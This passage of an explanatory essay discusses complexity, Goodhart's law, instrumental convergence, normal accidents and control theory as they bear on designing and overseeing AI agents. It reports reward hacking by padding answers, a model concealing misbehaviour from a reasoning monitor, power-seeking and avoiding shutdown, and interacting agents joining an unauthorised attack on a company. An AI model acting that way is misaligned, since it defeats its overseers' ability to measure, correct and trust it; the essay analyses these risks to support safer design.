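The AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that no future machine will overcome these difficulties. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), their reasoning is roughly as follows:

1. To build a machine that acts as well as people do in the open world, engineers need mathematical models that predict the relevant systems accurately enough.
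2. Minds, languages and societies are complex systems, which keep producing new kinds of elements and interactions.
3. Nobody can model such systems accurately enough, even by training a network on data, because the data come from a process that keeps changing.
4. So nobody can build such a machine.

People have no accurate model of society either, yet they act in it every day. Landgrebe and Smith can answer that evolution gave people these abilities without anyone modelling them. But training can do something similar, since networks learned to converse without anyone writing down equations for conversation. The first premise therefore seems false.

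*There Is No General AI* argued in 2019 that it was mathematically impossible to program a machine that masters human dialogue. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen tested several language models by having judges chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at once. When GPT-4.5 was told to play a certain character, the judges took it for the human 73 per cent of the time. Misleading a judge for five minutes is less than mastering dialogue, but the result counts against the idea that no machine can learn to handle a changing system from past examples of it.

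The third premise is stronger when it concerns acting on a whole society. A language model can learn from very many past conversations, but history contains few financial crises and no earlier economy in which artificial agents did much of the trading. This is the problem of repeatability again, and it affects governments as much as machines.

Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts made a more limited argument in 2023. He calculated in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* that nobody could predict the ball's path for more than about 12 bounces, even if they knew its starting position to within the width of an atom. If each bounce multiplies an error by five, 12 bounces turn an atom's width into more than two centimetres, nearly the width of the ball. Better reasoning can't extend the forecast much, because it can't supply the missing information about where the ball started. Heninger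 concludes that a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any person, would not be omniscient.

That seems right, and present systems are consistent with it. Even networks such as GraphCast haven't removed the limit on how far ahead we can forecast the weather. But such a machine could still be powerful.

### Winning without foresight

An agent in competition needs only to predict or act better than its rivals. Gwern Branwen makes this point in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, in reply to a related argument about problems that take too long to compute, and adds that small advantages can accumulate. A gambler who wins 51 per cent of even bets can't predict the result of any one bet, but after 10,000 independent bets of £1 she can expect to be £200 ahead, with about a 98 per cent chance of having made a profit. A trading program might profit from a small edge in the same way. The reply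 is weaker for decisions that an agent makes only once, such as whether to release a new species into a lake, because later decisions can't make up for a loss.

Agents can also correct errors as they arise. A good pinball player keeps the ball in play far longer than 12 bounces because she catches it with the flippers and aims it again. She only has to predict what it will do next. The method of Ott, Grebogi and Yorke controls chaotic systems in much the same way. But feedback helps only an agent that responds well to it. The untrained agents in the beer game saw their costs every week but went on to order more erratically.

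An agent may also be able to make its surroundings more predictable. A warehouse company that wants to use robots can mark the floor, fix the shelves in place and keep people out of the aisles, which is easier than building a robot for a crowded street. The training in the beer game had a similar effect, because each copy of the trained model dealt with neighbours that followed the same steady policy. Making a system more predictable in this way requires a good deal of control over it. Long and colleagues could put one model in all four positions, but a brewery can't normally choose how its wholesaler decides what to order.

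## Setting goals for artificial agents and keeping them under control

A brewery can at least choose the goal of its own ordering agent. Suppose it trains a language model to keep the cost of storage and unfilled orders low. There are then two means-end relations. The agent places orders as a means to low costs, which requires it to predict the supply chain. The brewery trains and supervises the agent as a means to getting sensible orders, so it has to predict how the agent will behave.

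Either relation can fail while the other works. If the agent avoids unfilled orders by turning away new customers, it has found an effective means to a goal that the brewery chose badly. In other cases the goal is well chosen, but training gives the agent a different one, which it pursues competently. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an agent trained to open chests with keys. It came to value collecting keys as well, and where keys were plentiful it gathered them and ignored the chests.

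### When a measure becomes a target

Designers usually express a goal as a measure that normally correlates with what they want. Goodhart's law, which limits how governments can use economic statistics, also applies to these measures. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can fail once somebody aims at it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains one of these, the regressional form, with a basketball team that picks players by height alone.

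| Form | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The measure and the goal are only partly correlated | The tallest candidates play well, but less well than their height suggests |
| Extremal | The correlation breaks down outside the usual range | The tallest man on record, at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk |
| Causal | The measure accompanies the goal without producing it | A boy who wants to grow takes up basketball because players are tall |
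| Adversarial | Somebody manipulates the measure | Candidates hide lifts in their socks |

The regressional form is often harmless. Suppose the brewery tests many ordering agents, and each agent's score is M = G + ξ, where G is its true quality and ξ is a random error. If G and ξ both follow bell curves with the same spread, an agent that scores 3 points above average is really about 1.5 points better than average. The brewery should still choose the agent with the highest score, but it should expect that agent to perform worse than its score suggests.

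*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when huge errors are more common than huge differences in quality, a higher score among the top scores is evidence of a worse agent. A fairly high score may come from a good agent or from a large error, but an extremely high score almost always comes from an error. The paper suggests that this may affect almost any algorithm that changes the complex environment it operates in.

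For the causal form, consider how developers train language models. They often use a second network, a reward model, which learns to predict how people would rate an answer, and then train the language model to get high predicted ratings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a reward model that relies on an answer's length because informative answers tend to be long. Suppose raters give 10 points for every useful fact, and people who write answers use 100 words plus 50 for each fact. The reward model never counts facts. It learns the rule

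predicted rating = (words − 100) ÷ 5

which fits every answer in its records.

| Answer | Useful facts | Words | Predicted rating | Actual rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, by a person | 4 | 300 | 40 | 40 |
| Long, by a person | 8 | 500 | 80 | 80 |
| Short, then padded by the language model | 4 | 500 | 80 | 40 |

The language model has done what its training rewards. The designer has confused the ratings of answers that happen to be 500 words long with the rating an answer would get if someone padded it to 500 words. A doctor who read the hospital records as evidence for large doses would make the same mistake. The designer can test for the problem by asking people to rate the same answer with and without the padding, but only if she suspects it.

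The measure fails in this example even though every relation is linear, so complexity isn't the cause. The extremal form does require a nonlinear relation, and the adversarial form requires feedback, because someone responds to being measured. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set the adversarial form aside in 2022 because its models were too weak to exhibit it. By 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues had found that training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning can lead the model to conceal its misbehaviour.

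### Why many goals favour the same means

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that some means are useful for a wide range of goals, and that many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue them. This claim is called instrumental convergence. For example, money, computing power and staying switched on would help an agent brew beer, cure cancer or count stars.

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of it in 2021. In a simplified example, an agent can let somebody switch it off, which leads to one final state, or enter a room from which it can reach any of three others. It values the four final states at 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order, cares about nothing else, and doesn't mind taking an extra step. There are 24 possible orders, and being switched off is best in only 6 of them. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

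Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here γ discounts later rewards as before, V*(s) is the most value an agent can collect from s onwards, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E averages over the possible goals. In the example, the room has a power of 3.75 and the switched-off state has 2.5. The general theorem is that, for most ways of assigning the rewards, a state with more options has at least as much power.

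Thorstad accepts the mathematics but thinks it supports much weaker conclusions than people draw from it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people. To show that artificial agents threaten humanity, one has to show that they would seek power to a catastrophic degree and regardless of the harm to others, which the theorem doesn't do.

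He also asks what would happen if the off switch led to "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things such as count sheep. If Dreamland had 30 final states and the room still had three, the agent's favourite final state would be in Dreamland for about 91 per cent of the possible preference orders. By the same reasoning as before, most agents would go there and stay. If that is right, designers have an easy remedy. But if a sensible agent would regard Dreamland's states as much the same as being switched off, then counting states was a poor guide to its behaviour in the original example too.

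The theorem gives designers a reason not to assume that an agent will accept shutdown unless they have trained it to. But the share of possible goals that favour survival isn't the probability that a trained agent will resist being switched off, because designers don't choose goals at random.

Thorstad's evidence that training will produce moderate goals is less convincing. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused, giving good moral reasons. But its answer to a question may differ from what it would do with tools and a task. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) cites tests by Lynch and colleagues in which models acting as agents pursued misaligned objectives far more often than in supervised evaluations.

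### Does convergence need a predictable world?

In Turner's model, the best policy depends on knowing where each act leads. This is harder to know in a complex system, which often gives agents more reason to gather resources. Suppose the brewery's agent can spend £100 on one of two beers. One will bring a profit of £40 and the other will only recover its cost. Waiting a month costs £5.

| What the agent knows | Expected profit from buying now | Expected profit from waiting |
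|---|---|---|
| Which beer will sell | £40 | £35 |
| Nothing now, but it will know in a month | £20 | £35 |
| Nothing now or later | £20 | £15 |

An agent does best to keep its money when it is uncertain now and will know more later. A ship's captain carries spare fuel for the same reason. The agent can see this advantage without detailed predictions, but it needs to know some rough regularities, such as that money will still buy beer next month and that a switched-off machine places no orders. These regularities hold in most complex systems.

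A plan to take over a government, by contrast, would depend on how millions of people respond, and no earlier case would be a close guide. Complexity therefore weakens the argument for grand schemes more than the argument for hoarding. It doesn't settle either argument, because an agent that can correct its errors as it goes may succeed without foreseeing much. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) adds that in many situations no option clearly offers more power than the others, so instrumental convergence predicts little. According to the paper, predictions should be better where an agent has a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power.

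### Required and accidental goals

*An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) separates two sources of such behaviour. Aristotle called a thing hypothetically necessary if a given end can't come about without it, as a house requires bricks and beams. People impose ends on an artificial agent through training and use. If they reward it for planning far ahead and then deploy it where resources are scarce, acquiring resources may become necessary for its end, even though nobody asked the agent to do this.

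Other behaviour arises by accident. In Aristotle's example, a man goes to the market to buy vegetables and happens to meet someone who owes him money. Each had a reason to be there, but neither planned to meet the other. Similarly, two artificial agents from different companies may interact in a way that neither company designed.

Calling an instrumental goal "necessary" is often too strong. A second warehouse would help the brewery's agent meet its goal, but the agent can meet it without one. On the coherence version of the principle of instrumental rationality, the agent doesn't need to buy the warehouse; only the effectiveness and expected utility versions could give it a reason to. Fourie also concludes that designers can't eliminate instrumental goals as they would a software bug, and should manage them instead. That is plausible for accidental goals, but a designer can remove a required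 goal by changing the end, the time allowed or the surroundings. Fourie himself recommends shorter planning horizons for this purpose.

The distinction is useful mainly because it helps designers decide how to look for each kind of goal. They can work out many of the required goals before they release an agent, by asking what it must do to achieve its final goal in the place where it will work. They will find most of the accidental ones only by watching the agent.

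### Trained networks and the people around them

Designers use training and supervision as means of getting an agent to behave as they intend. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt argued in 2023 that this is hard because deep neural networks are complex adaptive systems, like ecosystems and markets, and often gain new abilities as they grow. He thinks the usual engineering remedies of reliable parts, separate modules and spare copies don't address the difficulty. For example, networks often learn several copies of the same function, so a researcher who disables one may see no change, just as a geneticist may see none after removing a single gene.

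Complex systems can also behave as if they had goals that nobody gave them. During parts of the COVID-19 pandemic, people became less careful when cases fell and more careful when cases rose, so each infected person kept infecting about one other, and many policies had surprisingly little effect. Steinhardt fears that neural networks could acquire their own goals in a similar way. One objection is that a market consists of people who adapt, while a single artificial neuron has no goals. He replies that groups of neurons may come to act like agents, and that a released model interacts with people and companies, which already are agents.

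A developer can save a neural network, alter one connection, run the same input a thousand times and then restore the original, which nobody can do with a city. The network by itself is complex, but its behaviour is highly repeatable. Its users, however, keep changing, and some search for prompts that get round its safeguards.

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside argued in 2022 that the social setting contributes to accidents, and rejected the idea that every accident has a root cause at the start of a chain of events. Pressure to deliver quickly, competitors with lower standards, a small safety budget and too many false alarms can all contribute, though investigators may be unable to trace a given accident to any of them. Similarly, a doctor often can't tell whether smoking caused a particular patient's cancer, but can still advise people to stop. Following the safety engineer Nancy Leveson,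 Hendrycks and Woodside consider safety culture, an organisation's general attitude to safety, the most important factor to fix.

This is means-end reasoning that uses probabilities instead of causal chains, and its weakness is the evidence. Researchers can compare thousands of smokers with non-smokers, but Hendrycks and Woodside admit that nobody can run such trials on AI catastrophes. They rely instead on factors that proved useful in other dangerous industries but may not work for AI.

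### Perrow's normal accidents

Much of this thinking goes back to the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose *Normal Accidents* (1984) began with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The pumps that fed the plant's cooling system stopped. Backup pumps started, but maintenance workers had left their valves closed. A relief valve then stuck open, but the control panel showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. The operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted.

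Perrow classified systems by their interactions and their coupling. Interactions are "linear" if they follow an expected and visible sequence, and complex if parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. Coupling is tight if one event quickly and unavoidably leads to the next, and loose if there is slack in between. A dam is linear and tightly coupled, while a university is complex and loosely coupled. He thought serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, such as nuclear plants. Safety devices can add to the danger. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate that engineers had installed for safety came loose and blocked the coolant.

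Critics reply that better management could have prevented the Three Mile Island accident, Perrow's main example. The same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio eighteen months earlier, and nobody had properly warned the Three Mile Island operators. Other researchers found that aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are also complex and tightly coupled, operate for years with very few serious accidents. Perrow's categories are too rough to predict how often a system will fail, but they draw attention to coupling, which designers can change.

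On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped drive American share prices down by several per cent within minutes. An exchange in Chicago then halted trading in a key contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover. The pause gave traders time to react, though it didn't make the market any simpler. An artificial agent that drafts orders for a person to approve is likewise more loosely coupled to the world than one that sends them itself.

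### Großmann's case against a final solution

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that designers can't make agents safe once and for all. Alignment means making an AI system behave in accordance with human intentions or values. He makes three claims about it:

1. Alignment has no fixed target. People disagree about values, and their values change, partly because of the AI systems they use. Harm doesn't prove misalignment either, since a system can do what everyone wanted and have terrible effects decades later.
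2. Even with a fixed target, nobody can guarantee in general that a complex system will meet it. Checking even simple properties of a network can be computationally intractable, and for sufficiently expressive programs no procedure gives the right answer in every case.
3. Even systems that meet their targets can do harm together, or through their effects on society.

Großmann's proofs for the second claim concern the worst case, as he acknowledges. No program can decide for every other program whether it will ever stop, but anyone can see that a program that prints one word and ends will stop. A designer needs to check only one agent, and may be able to make it easy to check. "Not solvable" therefore means only that there is no general guarantee. Großmann's stronger point is that rare failures add up when an agent is used often. If an agent fails once in a million tasks and people give it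 ten million tasks a day, it fails about ten times a day.

The third claim holds even if the other two are wrong. One of his examples comes from Ensign and colleagues, who studied software that decides where to send the police. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but by chance the records list 51 offences in the north and 49 in the south. The software sends every patrol to the north, where officers find 100 more offences. The records now show 151 against 49, so the software keeps sending patrols north. Every new entry is accurate and the software works as specified, but because of this feedback loop, a chance difference of two recorded offences determines where the police go.

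Großmann concludes that societies should continuously monitor the effects of AI and make their institutions more resilient. Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, reaches a similar view by considering how agents are designed. The autonomy and creativity that make an agent useful also allow it to deceive and disobey, so Minai would settle for behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone. We expect the same of well-behaved people, but an artificial agent, unlike a person, can run as many copies at once.

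### The reply from control theory

*Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) defends a more optimistic view. Control theory is the mathematics of steering a system by measuring what it does and correcting it. Perrier wants to apply it at ten levels, from computer hardware through training to society. He considers the objection that modern networks are too large, too nonlinear and too full of emergent behaviour for such methods. He replies that engineers developed stochastic and robust control for systems they know only roughly, and that approximate models with short horizons can still yield useful limits on what may go wrong.

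Feedback can work even when the controller doesn't have an accurate model of the system. Suppose a safety score is 8 points from its target, and the controller tries to close half the gap each week. She knows only that her corrections have between 0.5 and 1.5 times the effect she expects. Each week the gap shrinks to between a quarter and three quarters of its previous size, so even in the worst case it is below half a point after ten weeks.

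Corrections help only if they bring the result closer to the goal. If a stricter filter annoys users so much that they learn to evade it, each correction may move the result further away. Engineers who design robust controllers begin by stating limits on how wrong their model can be. For an aircraft, wind-tunnel tests and earlier flights provide those limits, but there is no comparable source for a new kind of agent in a changing society.

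Perrier's own worked example doesn't remove this doubt. It treats training as

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − uₜ + ξₜ

where w stands for the network's connection strengths, u for the correction and ξ for random noise. A safety score is then a fixed weighted sum of those strengths, plus more noise. Both equations are linear, and the controller knows the weights. The example shows how the mathematics would join two levels, but not that it works on a real language model. The score is also only a measure, so a controller who holds it exactly on target may still fall foul of Goodhart's law. Perrier responds that this threatens every method of optimisation, and that robust control can allow for attempts to game the score.

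Großmann and Perrier disagree less than their titles suggest. Großmann denies that anyone can certify an agent once and then stop monitoring it, which is compatible with using a controller, because a controller monitors continuously. They differ on how much a designer can prove in advance, and so far the proofs cover systems much simpler than the ones people worry about.

### Design proposals and their costs

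Several proposals would help a designer who can't predict her agent in detail. Each can work where some property of linear causality fails.

| Proposal | Property it can do without | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Short planning horizons | Proportionality: small errors may grow large later | The agent neglects delayed effects |
| Limited aims | Proportionality: the measure may mislead at extremes | The designer gives up some of the benefit |
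| Staged deployment | Separability: the designer tests the joint effect | Delay, and false reassurance from small trials |
| Monitoring with correction | One-way order: effects feed back into control | Staff, false alarms and evasion |
| Testing groups of agents | Separability: agents may change one another's behaviour | Far more combinations to test |

Short horizons give an agent less reason to accumulate resources. Suppose an investment costs 1 and returns 100 after fifty steps. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the return is worth about 60 today, so the agent invests. With γ at 0.9, it is worth about 0.5, so the agent doesn't. Looking less far ahead can also improve decisions when the agent plans from an inaccurate model. But an agent with γ at 0.9 would fish a lake empty if the collapse were fifty steps away, so a person would have to set the quota. Short horizons also make agents less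 suited to the long projects that customers want them to complete.

Steinhardt suggests training models to pursue a variety of goals only up to a certain point, in the hope that they learn to have *limited aims* in general. An agent whose goal is to sell 100 cases has no reason to flood the market. But if it maximises its chance of selling 100, it may keep building reserves to raise that chance from 99 to 99.9 per cent. The designer therefore also has to limit how certain the agent tries to be, for example by letting it settle for any plan with a 95 per cent chance of success. The brewery must then accept that it will sometimes miss its target.

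*Staged deployment* means releasing an agent to a few users first and to more if nothing goes wrong. The designer needn't know how much the model, the software and the users each contribute to the result, but she does need a great many trials. If an agent completes 1,000 tasks without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, a million tasks would bring about 3,000 failures. The calculation also assumes that later tasks resemble the early ones. That may not hold as more people use the agent, just as the free shortcut works for ten drivers but not for many more.

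*Monitoring with correction* applies the idea of adaptive management to machines. Spizzirri argues for revising an agent's goals as well as its behaviour. He thinks a statement of values becomes dangerous once it stops changing in response to what the agent does, although a fixed statement is often adequate for a narrow tool that people supervise. Monitoring can also produce more false alarms than people can handle. Suppose 100 of a million actions are harmful, and a monitor catches 99 per cent of harmful actions but also flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. It catches 99 harmful actions and raises 9,999 false alarms. Staff who find that 99 alarms in 100 are false may stop checking them. Großmann also cites evidence that monitoring becomes less reliable when agents know about it.

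*Groups of agents* need separate tests, because agents that behave well alone may not do so together. Shen and colleagues, whom Großmann cites, compared single agents with organisations of agents built from models trained on the same ethical principles. The organisations met business goals better but did worse on ethical criteria. METR reported in August 2026 that interacting OpenAI agents had taken part in an unauthorised attack on the company Hugging Face, although some had recognised that it was outside their task. Testing every group is impractical, since ten agents can form 1,013 groups of two or more. A company could use copies of a single model to make the group more predictable, as in the beer game, but the copies may all share the same fault. Steinhardt prefers a variety of models that can check one another, though their goals may conflict more.

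Groups of agents can also overwhelm institutions without any agent misbehaving. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so people can lose control even if no machine gains it. One of its conditions for control is requisite variety, which means having enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. For example, if a planning office can read 50 public comments a week and residents' agents send it 5,000, the office can no longer find out what residents think, even if every comment is polite and accurate. The office could charge a small fee for each comment, but some residents would then stop writing.
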